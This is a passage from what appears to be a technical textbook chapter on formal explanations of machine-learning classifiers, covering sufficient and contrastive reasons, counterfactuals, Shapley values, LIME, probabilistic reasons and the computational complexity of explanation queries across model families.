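FAME was faster on all four networks and found shorter explanations on three, although the paper describes them as consistently shorter. Its bound is not exact, so some of the features it keeps may be unnecessary. On the convolutional traffic-sign network, the exact verifier spent about two more minutes per image and removed almost no further features. On the same network, VERIX+ alone returned longer explanations. It aims for minimal explanations, from which no feature can be removed, but a minimal explanation is not necessarily the smallest one.

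The 122 pixels in this reason make up 16% of an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. Even so, the reason only covers changes of up to 0.05 in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1. A person couldn't make sense of the pixels as a list but can view them as a highlighted area. Verified explanations are much more practical for small networks with meaningful features, such as the heart-attack network in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification*.

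### Counterfactual inputs

A contrastive reason names the features to change but not their new values. A counterfactual is a complete input with a different class. People usually want the closest one, which is the input y that solves

minimise d(x, y) subject to f(y) ≠ f(x),

where d measures the size of the change. If all features are yes/no and d counts how many of them change, the closest counterfactual corresponds to the smallest contrastive reason.

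With numeric features, the answer depends on d. *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) uses a decision tree based on age and body mass index (BMI). The tree predicts "yes" for people under 18 with a BMI of at least 30, people from 18 to 39 with a BMI of at least 27, and people of 40 or over with a BMI of at least 25. For a patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, the prediction is "yes". The table lists the regions where the prediction is "no" and the change in the patient's values needed to get just inside each.

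| Region with the answer "no" | Change | Features changed | Euclidean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 or over, BMI below 25 | BMI down by 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 18 to 39, BMI below 27 | Age down by 2, BMI down by 1 | 2 | 2.2 |
| Under 18, BMI below 30 | Age down by 24 | 1 | 24 |

The closest counterfactual by Euclidean distance changes both features, but changing BMI alone is enough. The features that change in a closest counterfactual therefore need not form a minimal contrastive reason. The patient cannot get younger, so the only useful counterfactual here is a BMI below 25 at the same age. An analyst can rule out changes in age by setting d to infinity for them.

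The same calculation works for any decision tree. For each leaf of another class, we move every feature to the nearest value the leaf allows, then choose the leaf that requires the smallest total change. For neural networks, the verifier's counterexamples are also counterfactuals, but they may change many features at once and are not guaranteed to be the closest.

Someone who wants to know what to do after a rejection needs a counterfactual, because a sufficient reason can mislead them. An applicant with none of the lender's four features has three minimal sufficient reasons for the rejection: the lack of income, the lack of history and collateral, and the lack of history and a guarantor. If the lender mentions only the income, the applicant may find a job, apply again and be rejected again. The contrastive reasons are {x1, x2} (income and history) and {x1, x3, x4} (income, collateral and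 a guarantor), and gaining all the features in either set would lead to approval. Which set is easier to achieve depends on the applicant, since some may find a guarantor sooner than they can build a credit history, which can take years.

### When there are too many reasons

One objection to minimal reasons is that a single prediction can have very many of them. If an applicant has all 30 features, the earlier classifier that approves anyone with at least 15 gives an approval with about 155 million minimal sufficient reasons. Whoever produces the explanation can choose the most convenient one, and two honest analysts may give the same applicant different reasons.

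Stating a preference in advance reduces this freedom. The simplest preference is for a reason with the fewest features. We can also give each feature a weight, for example a high one if the applicant cannot check its value, and look for the reason with the lowest total weight. Izza and colleagues show that this reason is a minimum-weight hitting set of the contrastive reasons, which a solver can search for directly. Finding it is NP-hard in general, even for trees, and several reasons may tie.

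Sometimes there are far fewer contrastive reasons than sufficient ones. Suppose a classifier reads 20 features in ten pairs and approves if every pair contains at least one "yes". For an applicant with "yes" everywhere, a minimal sufficient reason consists of one feature from each pair, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 of them. The only minimal contrastive reasons are the ten pairs.

Darwiche combines all the sufficient reasons in one formula, which he calls the complete reason. It is the weakest condition that guarantees the class and uses only the input's own values, joined by AND and OR. For the applicant with all four features, the complete reason is the lender's rule itself, x1 AND (x2 OR (x3 AND x4)). For the applicant without a credit history, it shrinks to x1 AND x3 AND x4. In the example with ten pairs, it expresses all 1,024 sufficient reasons in ten short parts.

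Neither approach solves the case where an applicant needs 15 of 30 features. An applicant with all 30 has to lose 16 to be rejected, so there are about 145 million minimal contrastive reasons, and a formula made only of AND and OR would be hard to read. "You have 30 of the features and need 15" is a better explanation, but it gives a count rather than a set of features.

### When a reason is too long or too narrow

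Even a single minimal reason can be too long to read, as the results for images show. An analyst can get a shorter one by requiring it to hold only for inputs near x, or only with high probability, but both options weaken the guarantee. A contrastive reason may also be short when a sufficient one is long, as in the parity classifier.

With numeric features, a sufficient reason can also be too narrow. It fixes each of its features at an exact value, so it may apply to hardly anyone else. Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering Inflated Explanations*, address this by widening each value to a range. Their example is a grading rule with marks from 0 to 10:

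score = max(0.3 × quiz + 0.6 × exam + 0.1 × homework, project).

A score of at least 7 but below 9 earns a B. A student with 5 in the quiz, 10 in the exam, 5 in the homework and 8 in the project has a score of 8. The quiz and project marks form a minimal sufficient reason for the B. Raising the quiz mark to 10 or the project mark to 9 would be enough for an A, so every sufficient reason includes both marks. Another order of deletion would therefore give the same reason for this student, although the paper says it would give a different one.

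"Quiz = 5 and project = 8" describes very few students. To widen the ranges, we look at the extremes of the exam and homework marks. If both are 10, they contribute 7 points, so the quiz mark must stay below 6.67 to keep the score under 9. If both are 0, the project mark must be at least 7 to secure the B. The wider reason is

quiz below 6.67, and project at least 7 but below 9.

It guarantees a B whatever the other marks are. In general, the program extends each range in steps and checks after each one that the class cannot change. This takes extra solver calls, as it did on the heart-attack network.

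The order of widening also matters, because widening the range for one feature can limit how far another can be widened. For the patient aged 42 with a BMI of 28, widening age first gives "at least 18, with a BMI of at least 27". Widening BMI first gives "at least 40, with a BMI of at least 25". Each explanation covers some people the other doesn't. Darwiche's general reason, a version of the complete reason that allows ranges, joins the two with OR. The result is easy to read for this patient, but with more features the formula can become too long, and the analyst again has to choose which part to report.

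## Scoring the features behind a prediction

A minimal sufficient reason either includes a feature or leaves it out, so it cannot show that income matters more to the lender than a guarantor does. Feature scores address this by giving each feature a number. A minimal sufficient reason can also be too long to read. Probabilistic reasons address this by naming a few features that usually, but not always, determine the class.

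### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. To apply them to a prediction, we treat the features as the members and choose a value function v, which assigns a number to every set S of features. The usual choice is the classifier's average output when the features in S keep their present values:

v(S) = average of f(z) over the inputs z that agree with x on S.

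Suppose we learn the applicant's features one at a time in a random order, and note how much each one changes this average. The Shapley value of feature i is its average change over all orders:

φi = sum, over all sets S without i, of [|S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly the features in S come before i. The table shows the calculation of the value of income for the applicant who has all four features, assuming all 16 applicants are equally likely.

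| Features already known | Average before | Average with income | Change | Share of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5/16 | 5/8 | 5/16 | 1/4 |
| History | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Collateral | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| Guarantor | 3/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 1/12 |
| History, collateral | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| History, guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| Collateral, guarantor | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
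| All three | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each change by its share and adding the results gives 83/192 for income. The same calculation gives 27/192 for credit history and 11/192 each for collateral and the guarantor. The four values add up to 11/16, the difference between this applicant's output of 1 and the average output of 5/16.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lists four properties that only Shapley values have together. The scores add up to the difference just described, features that contribute equally get equal scores, a feature that never changes v gets zero, and the scores for a sum of two models are the sums of their scores. But Shapley values have these properties for any value function, so the properties don't determine which one to use. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so programs usually estimate the scores, although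 they can calculate them exactly for some model families.

### What the scores compare the input with

When features depend on each other, there are two ways to calculate the average. The observational version averages over inputs that have the known values. The interventional version averages over every input in the data, after setting the known features to their known values. The lender in the earlier example looks only at collateral. In a population where everyone with a guarantor also has collateral, there are three possible combinations, which we assume are equally likely. Two of them include collateral, so the average output is 2/3. The table gives the scores for an applicant with both features.

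| Version | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Interventional | 1/3 | 0 |

The observational version credits the guarantor because every applicant with a guarantor also has collateral, even though the lender ignores guarantors. The interventional version avoids this, but it runs the classifier on impossible applicants who have a guarantor and no collateral. Neither version is wrong, but an analyst who wants to know which features the classifier uses needs the interventional one, which is the default in the widely used program SHAP.

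The scores also depend on the background data over which the program averages. In a linear model, the interventional score of a feature is its weight times the difference between its value and its average in the background data. In the lender's point system, a credit history scores 0.2 points if 90% of the background applicants have one, and 1.8 points if only 10% do. If we instead score the decision and use a single applicant with none of the features as the background, the four scores become 7/12, 3/12, 1/12 and 1/12.

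Changing the background population can reverse the sign of a feature's score. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) considers the model x1 − x2² and a person with x2 = 4. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, x2² averages 13 and the person's score for x2 is −16 + 13 = −3. If x2 is spread evenly between 2 and 8, x2² averages 28 and the score is −16 + 28 = +12. In both cases, raising x2 from 4 lowers the output. This is a simple instance of the problem behind the impossibility theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues.

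Estimating feature scores adds random variation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) traces it to the random choice of feature sets and background rows, and to randomness in training the model. Two runs on the same prediction can therefore rank the features differently.

### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) takes its scores from a small linear model that imitates the classifier near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the steps:

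1. Write the input as a list of ones, one for each word, image segment or other readable feature.
2. Create many altered lists by switching a random number of randomly chosen ones to zero.
3. Convert each list back into an input and record the classifier's probability for the class in question.
4. Give each altered input the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where D is its distance from the original and σ is the kernel width.
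5. Select at most K features with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero, and fit their coefficients by least squares.

The kernel width sets the size of the neighbourhood. To see its effect, we can fit a linear model to the lender's decisions around the applicant who has all four features, using each of the 16 possible lists once and keeping every feature in the model. If D is the Euclidean distance between lists, each removed feature multiplies an applicant's weight by the same factor.

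| Factor per removed feature | Income | History | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all applicants count equally) | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 1/9 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

With equal weights, the coefficients equal the earlier partial dependence effects. In the narrowest neighbourhood, only income counts, because losing any other single feature does not lead to rejection. That model is exact for the applicant and the four nearest neighbours, but wrong for the three applicants who have income and are still rejected. No width is correct in general, so a LIME explanation should include the width and, ideally, the results for a narrower and a wider one.

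Ribeiro and colleagues warn that a classifier may be too irregular for any linear model to imitate, even close to the input. They suggest measuring how well the linear model matches the classifier's predictions on the altered inputs. The chosen features also cannot express some behaviour. For example, the presence or absence of individual image segments cannot explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro".

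LIME can still uncover serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it classified 94% of unseen messages correctly. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. Counting the word in the data confirmed the problem, so nobody had to trust LIME's exact scores.

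### Can an irrelevant feature get the highest score?

In a series of papers, Huang and Marques-Silva argue that even exactly computed Shapley values mislead people. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient reason, and irrelevant otherwise. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), they point out that an adversarial example that changes as few features as possible never changes an irrelevant one. They conclude that irrelevant features should have no importance.

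Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) give a small counterexample with four yes/no features in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. We can think of the classifier as an alarm with a mute switch (x1) and three sensors (x2, x3 and x4). The alarm sounds if the mute switch is off and exactly one sensor is triggered. Suppose the mute switch is off and no sensor is triggered, so the alarm is silent. The only minimal sufficient reason for the silence is that no sensor is triggered. The mute switch is irrelevant, since the alarm would be silent with the switch in either position.

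| Feature | Relevant? | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Mute switch off | No | 0.172 |
| Each untriggered sensor | Yes | −0.120 |

The mute switch, which is irrelevant here, has the largest score in absolute terms because the Shapley value also counts situations in which we don't know the state of the sensors. If we know nothing, the alarm sounds in 3 of 16 cases, and learning that the mute switch is off doubles this to 3 of 8. The switch stops mattering only once we know that all three sensors are untriggered.

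Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four yes/no features. In 62% of them, an irrelevant feature had a larger absolute score than a relevant one for at least one input. Only about 10% of inputs showed such a reversal, and in less than 0.2% an irrelevant feature outscored all others, as in the alarm example. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that these reversals occur for functions with any number of variables.

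Huang and Marques-Silva found such reversals in published classifiers too. They occurred for 151 of the 768 possible patients in a decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of the 486 possible inputs in a tree that judges whether fruit is ripe. For one patient with a positive diagnosis, the absence of petechiae (small spots on the skin) scored −0.143, although the diagnosis would have been the same with petechiae. Two relevant features scored 0.045 each.

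### How strong the objection is

One objection is that the scores and the reasons measure different things, so they need not agree. Huang and Marques-Silva answer that no sensible definition of importance would allow a decisive feature to score zero while an irrelevant one scores highest. They also quote the original case for Shapley values in machine learning, according to which any feature that doesn't influence the prediction gets a contribution of zero.

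That promise holds only in a narrow sense. A feature is certain to score zero if learning its value never changes the average prediction, whichever other features are known, as with a redundant feature. The mute switch is not redundant, since it can silence the alarm when one sensor is triggered. The score correctly describes what we would expect when we know only some of the features, and a doctor may want to know that the absence of petechiae usually counts against meningitis. But the score does not show whether the feature mattered given this patient's other symptoms, though many people would read it that way.

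Some of the counterexamples also depend on how the output is coded. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever x1 = 1. If x1 = 0, it outputs −1/2 or 3/2, depending on x2. For the input (1, 1), x1 alone determines the output but scores 0, while x2 scores 1/4. x1 scores 0 because −1/2 and 3/2 lie on either side of 1 and their effects cancel. If we recode the output as 1 when it equals 1 and as 0 otherwise, x1 scores 1/2 and x2 scores 0. This recoding does not help with the alarm, whose outputs are already 0 and 1.

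The essay *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts that these scores are flawed but defends using them. It treats the criticisms as guidance for research and argues against "explainability perfectionism" in applied work. This defence is reasonable if the scores only suggest what to investigate, but poor if someone uses them to tell a patient or an applicant which features decided the outcome.

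### Scores based on sufficient reasons

*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) blames the value function for these reversals, not Shapley's formula. The replacement that Létoffé and colleagues use is

v(S) = 1 if S is a sufficient reason, and 0 otherwise.

When the features are taken one at a time, in any order, exactly one of them completes a sufficient reason. A feature's corrected score is the share of orders in which it is the one that does this. The score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. For the silent alarm, the mute switch gets 0 and each sensor gets 1/3. *The Explanation Game* compares this score with measures of voting power, which give weight to members whose vote can decide the outcome.

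Other proposals use the same reasons differently. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) also draws on the Banzhaf index, which gives all sets of the other features equal weight. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (2023) scores a feature by the share of minimal sufficient reasons that contain it, and has a weighted version that accounts for the length of each reason. *Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (2023) identifies both versions as known voting indices. The table applies these scores to the lender's applicant with all four features.

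| Score | Income | History | Collateral | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Shapley value | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Corrected Shapley value | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Banzhaf index | 0.63 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Share of minimal reasons | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Weighted share | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

All of the scores rank income first, but they differ on whether credit history matters more than collateral. Requiring a score to respect relevance therefore doesn't settle which score to use, and an analyst still has to say what the score measures.

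Corrected scores can be slow to compute, and according to Létoffé and colleagues, nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for them. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) explains that a general one is unlikely because deciding whether a feature is relevant is NP-hard even for some very simple classifiers, and computing a score that is zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also decide whether it is relevant. The program nuSHAP therefore samples random orders. For complex models it also checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs, so it may count a set as sufficient when there is an exception outside the sample.

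Létoffé and colleagues compared the feature rankings from nuSHAP and SHAP on 11 datasets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to the top few features. They report essentially no correlation, but the average overlap ranged from 0 for handwritten digits to 0.84 for a dataset of iris flowers. The iris dataset has only four features, so any two rankings of them overlap a good deal.

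### Reasons that usually hold

A probabilistic reason keeps the form of a sufficient reason but allows exceptions. We fix the features in S, draw the others at random and ask how often the class stays the same. S is a local δ-sufficient reason for input x if

Pr( f(z) = f(x), given that z agrees with x on S ) ≥ δ.

With δ = 1 this is an ordinary sufficient reason, provided that every input has a positive probability. A slightly lower δ can shorten the explanation considerably. Suppose a classifier approves anyone with at least 15 of 30 features, and an applicant has all 30. An explanation that guarantees approval must include 15 of them. If each feature outside the explanation is present with probability one half, seven are enough for a 95% probability of approval.

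The drawback is that the deletion procedure no longer works reliably, because fixing another feature can lower the probability. Suppose a machine reads two dials with three positions each and accepts if both dials are at position 1 or neither is, and suppose both are at position 1. Fixing both dials gives a probability of acceptance of 1, fixing either one gives 1/3, and fixing neither gives 5/9. If we require at least 1/2, deletion stops with both dials fixed because it cannot free just one, even though fixing neither would also qualify. Finding a minimal local reason of this kind is NP-hard even for decision trees.

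### One set of features for all inputs

The global version averages this probability over all inputs. We draw a random input x, then a second input z that agrees with x on S, and measure how often the classifier gives both the same class. The table compares this global probability with the local one for an applicant whose only feature is income and whom the lender rejects.

| Features fixed | Local: the applicant with only income | Global: all applicants |
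|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Income | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Income, history | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| Income, history, collateral | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Fixing income makes this applicant's rejection harder to predict, because most applicants with income get the loan. But it makes the decision certain for everyone without income, so the average rises. *Unifying Formal Explanations* proves that, for any distribution of inputs, the global probability never falls when we fix another feature, so deletion works again. If we require a global probability of 90%, we can free the guarantor and then the collateral, but not the history as well.

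The paper also examines how much each further feature adds. The value of a set S as a global contrastive reason is how often the class changes when we redraw the features in S at random and keep the rest. If the features are independent, this value has diminishing returns (it is submodular). In the lender example, redrawing credit history changes 19% of decisions by itself, but adds only 9 percentage points if we already redraw income. Global sufficient reasons have growing returns instead (their value is supermodular). Fixing credit history adds 7 points by itself and 14 once income is fixed. The local values are neither submodular nor supermodular.

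These properties make some global explanations easier to compute than local ones. For decision trees with independent features, a minimal global δ-sufficient reason can be found in polynomial time. If the distribution consists of the rows of a dataset, the same is true for any classifier that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles, for which the local problem remains NP-hard. Finding the smallest set is harder. If the features are also independent, diminishing returns guarantee that adding the most useful feature at each step gives a global contrastive reason larger than the smallest one by at most a factor proportional to the logarithm of the number of rows. For sufficient reasons, the factor also depends on how steeply the returns grow.

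However, using a dataset as the distribution can make the result meaningless. If a bank records income to the cent and no two customers earn the same, the only row that matches a customer's income is that customer's own. Income alone then has a global probability of 1, whatever the classifier predicts.

### Learning the best few features

*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* avoids this problem by drawing features independently, with every value possible. It looks for the set K of at most k features with the highest global probability. The method writes the two classes as −1 and +1 and splits the classifier into a sum of terms, each of which involves a particular set of features. The global probability is then

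(1 + W) / 2,

where W is the sum of the squared coefficients of all terms that use only features in K. For the lender, the constant term is −3/8 and the term for income has the coefficient 5/8. Fixing income therefore gives (1 + 9/64 + 25/64) / 2 = 49/64, the 0.77 in the table.

The algorithm finds the large coefficients by running the classifier on chosen pairs of inputs. It discards groups of terms whose combined weight is small, drops features with little influence and tries every set of up to k of the remaining features. With high probability, the result is within a chosen ε of the best possible. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable in k, 1/ε and the largest number of values a feature can take.

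One experiment was designed to mislead the greedy method, which adds one feature at a time. A decoy feature helped by itself, while the other important features helped only in combination. The new algorithm found the right set in all 40 runs. The greedy method chose a set with an error of 25% in 28 of the 30 runs where the right set had at least three features.

The difference between the new algorithm and the greedy method was much smaller on neural networks trained on nine real datasets. The new algorithm found the best set in 246 of 270 runs and the greedy method in 211, and the greedy method's probability was never more than 1.8 percentage points below the best. For sets of five features, the new algorithm took between 4 and 41 minutes on the five datasets reported in detail, while the greedy method took less than a second. The experiments used 100 times fewer samples than the proof requires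 and an ε of 0.35, which is a very loose guarantee because the error at the best set cannot exceed 0.5. An analyst with ordinary tabular data could reasonably start with the greedy method, then use the new algorithm to look for combinations the greedy method might have missed.

The assumption of independence affects one of the results. For a network trained on the COMPAS data, the best three features were whether a person is over 31, whether they have more than two prior offences and whether they are under 25. Drawing features independently produces some people who are both over 31 and under 25, so the reported 86% agreement is partly measured on impossible cases.

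### When a score is enough

A score is enough when a person will check what it suggests in another way, as with the word "Posting". A developer can use Shapley values or LIME to decide which features to examine first, then change those features and see what the classifier does. Anyone reporting the scores should state which output they describe, the value function or neighbourhood, and the background data. Repeating the calculation with other random draws shows which parts of the ranking are stable.

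A claim about which features decided a case needs a guarantee that feature scores don't provide. Suppose a lender tells an applicant that having a guarantor made no difference. A score near zero for that feature does not support the claim, and a large score does not refute it. The lender should instead check whether the guarantor belongs to any minimal sufficient reason for the decision. To claim that having a guarantor never affects any applicant's decision, the lender has to prove that the feature is redundant.

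A probabilistic reason is suitable when the guaranteed one is too long and occasional exceptions are acceptable, for example in a summary of how a classifier usually behaves. The analyst should state the probability and the distribution used to calculate it, and check who the exceptions are. A reason that holds for 95% of applicants may fail for nearly everyone in a small group and mislead those who rely on it.

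## Which model families can be analysed, and at what cost

To show that a guarantor made no difference to a decision, or that guarantors never do, a lender needs an exact computation. The time this takes depends heavily on the family the classifier belongs to. The table covers four queries about classifiers with yes/no features:

- Redundant: is it true that a given feature never changes the class?
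- Nearest change: can changing at most k features alter the class of a given input?
- Check: is a given set of features a sufficient reason?
- Smallest: is there a sufficient reason of at most k features?

| Family | Feature behaviour | Decision boundary | One prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Redundant: P | Nearest change: P | Check: P. Smallest: NP-complete |
| Free decision diagram | Redundant: P | Nearest change: P | Check: P. Smallest: NP-complete |
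| Linear or additive model | Redundant: coNP-complete | Nearest change: P | Check: P. Smallest: P |
| Rule list or DNF | Redundant: NP-hard | Nearest change: NP-hard | Find one minimal reason: NP-hard |
| Tree ensemble | Redundant: coNP-complete | Nearest change: NP-complete | Check: coNP-complete. Smallest: Σ2P-complete |
| ReLU network | Redundant: coNP-complete | Nearest change: NP-complete | Check: coNP-complete. Smallest: Σ2P-complete |

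A free decision diagram is a binary decision diagram in which no path tests a feature twice. Barceló et al. and Bassan et al. give the results for diagrams, linear models and networks, and Audemard et al. give the results for rules. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* covers ensembles, and *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) adds results for additive models and for redundancy in ensembles.

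Audemard's nine queries divide the families in a similar way: trees support all nine, while DNFs, rule lists, random forests, boosted trees and two kinds of yes/no neural network support none. The queries include identifying redundant, mandatory and monotone features, counting and listing the inputs in a class, and finding the member of a class farthest from a typical example. The others are for explanations, namely one minimal sufficient reason, the nearest counterfactuals, and what Audemard and colleagues call a minimum-cardinality explanation, which switches as many of the input's "yes" features as possible to "no" without changing the class. Trees support this last query, even though finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree's prediction is NP-complete, because switching features off is easier than letting them vary freely.

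### Why questions about rules and networks are hard

The hardness proofs start from the satisfiability problem. We have a list of conditions, each of the form "at least one of these holds", and want to know whether any input meets them all. A polynomial-time algorithm for this problem would prove that P = NP. Take three conditions on two features, a and b:

(a OR b), (NOT a OR b), (NOT b).

We can turn them into a rule list by rejecting every input that breaks a condition:

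1. If a and b are both "no", reject.
2. If a is "yes" and b is "no", reject.
3. If b is "yes", reject.
4. Otherwise, approve.

This list never approves anyone, so no input meets all three conditions. We can see this easily with two features, but nobody knows a method that can always check it quickly when there are hundreds of features and thousands of rules.

Audemard and colleagues show that an answer to any of their queries would settle whether the conditions can be met. Let F be the list of conditions and t a feature that does not appear in F.

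| Query | Classifier approves if | Answer if no input meets F |
|---|---|---|
| How many inputs does it approve? | F holds | None |
| Is t redundant? | F holds and t is "yes" | Yes |
| Is the classifier monotone in t? | F holds and t is "no" | Yes |
| Is t mandatory for approval? | F holds, or all features are "yes" | Yes |
| What is the nearest change for the input with "yes" everywhere? | F holds and some feature is "no" | There is none |

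If some input meets F, every answer changes. In the second row, for example, t then decides that input's class, so t is not redundant.

The proof works for any family that can express such conditions compactly. For a random forest with k conditions, we build one small tree per condition and add k − 1 trees that always reject. A majority then needs k votes, so the forest approves only if all k conditions hold. For ReLU networks, Barceló and colleagues build logical gates out of single units. max(0, 1 − x) computes NOT, and max(0, x1 + … + xn − (n − 1)) computes AND. Combining these gives OR.

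A DNF approves an input if any one of its rules applies, so finding an approved input is easy. Finding a rejected input is harder because it has to break every rule at once, which is again a satisfiability problem. Audemard and colleagues count DNFs as hard because they require a query to be easy for both classes. In practice, having one easy class can still help. If a lender's rules list only grounds for approval, we can find the nearest approval for a rejected applicant by comparing the applicant with each rule and counting the unmet conditions, but finding the nearest rejection for an approved applicant may take a long search.

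### Why trees escape

If a tree never tests a feature twice on one path, every leaf can be reached by some input, because we can give each feature the value the path requires. We can therefore check whether any input is approved by looking for an approving leaf. No input reaches two leaves, so we can count approvals by adding up the number of inputs that reach each approving leaf, and check for redundancy by comparing leaves in pairs. Swapping the leaf labels exchanges the two classes, so neither class is harder to analyse than the other.

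The satisfiability proof fails for trees because writing the conditions as a tree can make them much longer. The earlier classifier with ten pairs of features approves if every pair contains at least one "yes". A rule list for it needs 11 rules: one to reject each pair with two "no" answers, and one to approve everyone else. A tree needs at least 1,024 approving leaves. There are 1,024 inputs with exactly one "yes" in each pair, and no two of them can share an approving leaf, because the path to that leaf must confirm a "yes" in every pair. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree therefore starts from a much longer description than the rule list.

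Finding the smallest sufficient reason remains hard for trees because, although we can check any one set of features quickly, there are exponentially many sets. Trying every set of up to k features is practical only when k is small, as with contrastive reasons. Ordyniak and colleagues show that, under a standard assumption, no algorithm can keep k out of the exponent of its running time.

### One input or all inputs

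Every local query has a global version, which can be harder or easier to compute. Each cell in the table from Bassan and colleagues gives the complexity for one input, followed by the complexity for all inputs. Every entry except P means that the problem is complete for that class.

| Question | Free decision diagrams | Linear classifiers | ReLU networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set of features sufficient? | P / P | P / coNP | coNP / coNP |
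| Is there a sufficient set of at most k features? | NP / P | P / coNP | Σ2P / coNP |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP / P | coNP / coNP | Π2P / coNP |
| Is this feature necessary? | P / P | P / P | P / coNP |
| What share of inputs keeps its class if we fix this set? | P / P | #P / #P | #P / #P |

For a given input, a feature is redundant here if it belongs to no minimal sufficient reason, and necessary if it belongs to all of them.

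Linear classifiers are easy to analyse when the answer depends only on the lowest or highest possible total. For example, the applicant in the lender's point system has seven points and needs five. To check whether income and history are sufficient, we compute the lowest total the applicant can reach when the other features vary. That total is five, so they are sufficient. The global version is the subset-sum problem again, because we must determine whether any applicant can have a total so close to the threshold that the remaining features determine the decision.

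This also explains why it is hard to tell whether a feature is redundant in a linear classifier, even at one input. The applicant has seven points, two more than needed. The guarantor, worth one point, belongs to a minimal reason if freeing other features can put more than one but at most two points at risk. Freeing the credit history puts exactly two at risk, so the guarantor is relevant. Finding such a combination can be very hard when there are many weights with many digits.

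Some global questions about linear classifiers depend only on the highest or lowest possible total. Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2025), in *On the Complexity of Global Necessary Reasons to Explain Classification*, study conditions that every input in a class must meet. These can compare features with each other as well as with fixed values. For example, "x1 = 1 and x2 = x3" means that the first feature is "yes" and the next two agree. To check a condition for loan approval, we find the highest total among the applicants who violate it. The condition holds if that total is below the threshold. Calautti and colleagues show that even the most informative conditions can be found quickly for linear classifiers and free decision diagrams. For ReLU networks, checking a single condition is coNP-complete. These conditions can reveal bias, for instance if being male turns out to be necessary for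 getting a loan.

For decision diagrams and networks, finding the smallest sufficient set is easier globally than for one input, because the classifier as a whole has only one minimal sufficient set. For a network that reads 784 pixels, 784 verifier calls would identify this set, provided they all finish. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a single image could take exponentially many calls. However, the global set may be of little use. If Wurm is right that most trained networks respond at least slightly to nearly every feature, it will contain almost all the pixels.

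The first three global questions are coNP-complete for both linear classifiers and networks with hidden layers. Small whole-number weights make linear classifiers easy to analyse but do not help with networks, as Barceló and colleagues show for counting. They also show that a polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the number of inputs a linear classifier approves to within any chosen percentage, even if the weights have many digits. Under standard assumptions, no such algorithm exists for networks.

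The usual complexity classes also do not separate shallow networks from deep ones, because the hardness proofs need only a few layers. Barceló and colleagues therefore use parameterized complexity, with the number of permitted changes as the parameter. They prove that, for networks whose weights have few digits, finding a nearest change is strictly harder with 36 layers than with 6, assuming that a certain hierarchy of complexity classes is strict.

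### Additive models

An additive model has one curve per feature, but not every question about it is easy to answer. *Additive Models Explained* shows that the difficulty depends on the question, the type of curve and the values the features can take.

| Question | Few values per feature, any curves | Continuous features, spline curves | Continuous features, neural networks as curves |
|---|---|---|---|
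| Check a sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-hard |
| Nearest change | P | P | NP-complete |
| Redundant feature | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Shapley values of the score | P | P | #P-complete |
| Shapley values of the class | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Applying the greedy method for linear models to an additive model requires the highest and lowest points of each feature's curve. If a feature has only a few values, we can try them all. A cubic spline is made of cubic polynomial pieces, so its extremes lie at the ends of pieces or where the slope is zero. A neural network with a single input can produce a curve with very many bends. Different ranges of the input can then represent different combinations of yes/no features, so a single curve can encode a satisfiability problem. The additive structure still helps,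 because finding the smallest reason takes only a polynomial number of calls to a solver, whereas the problem is Σ2P-complete for ordinary networks.

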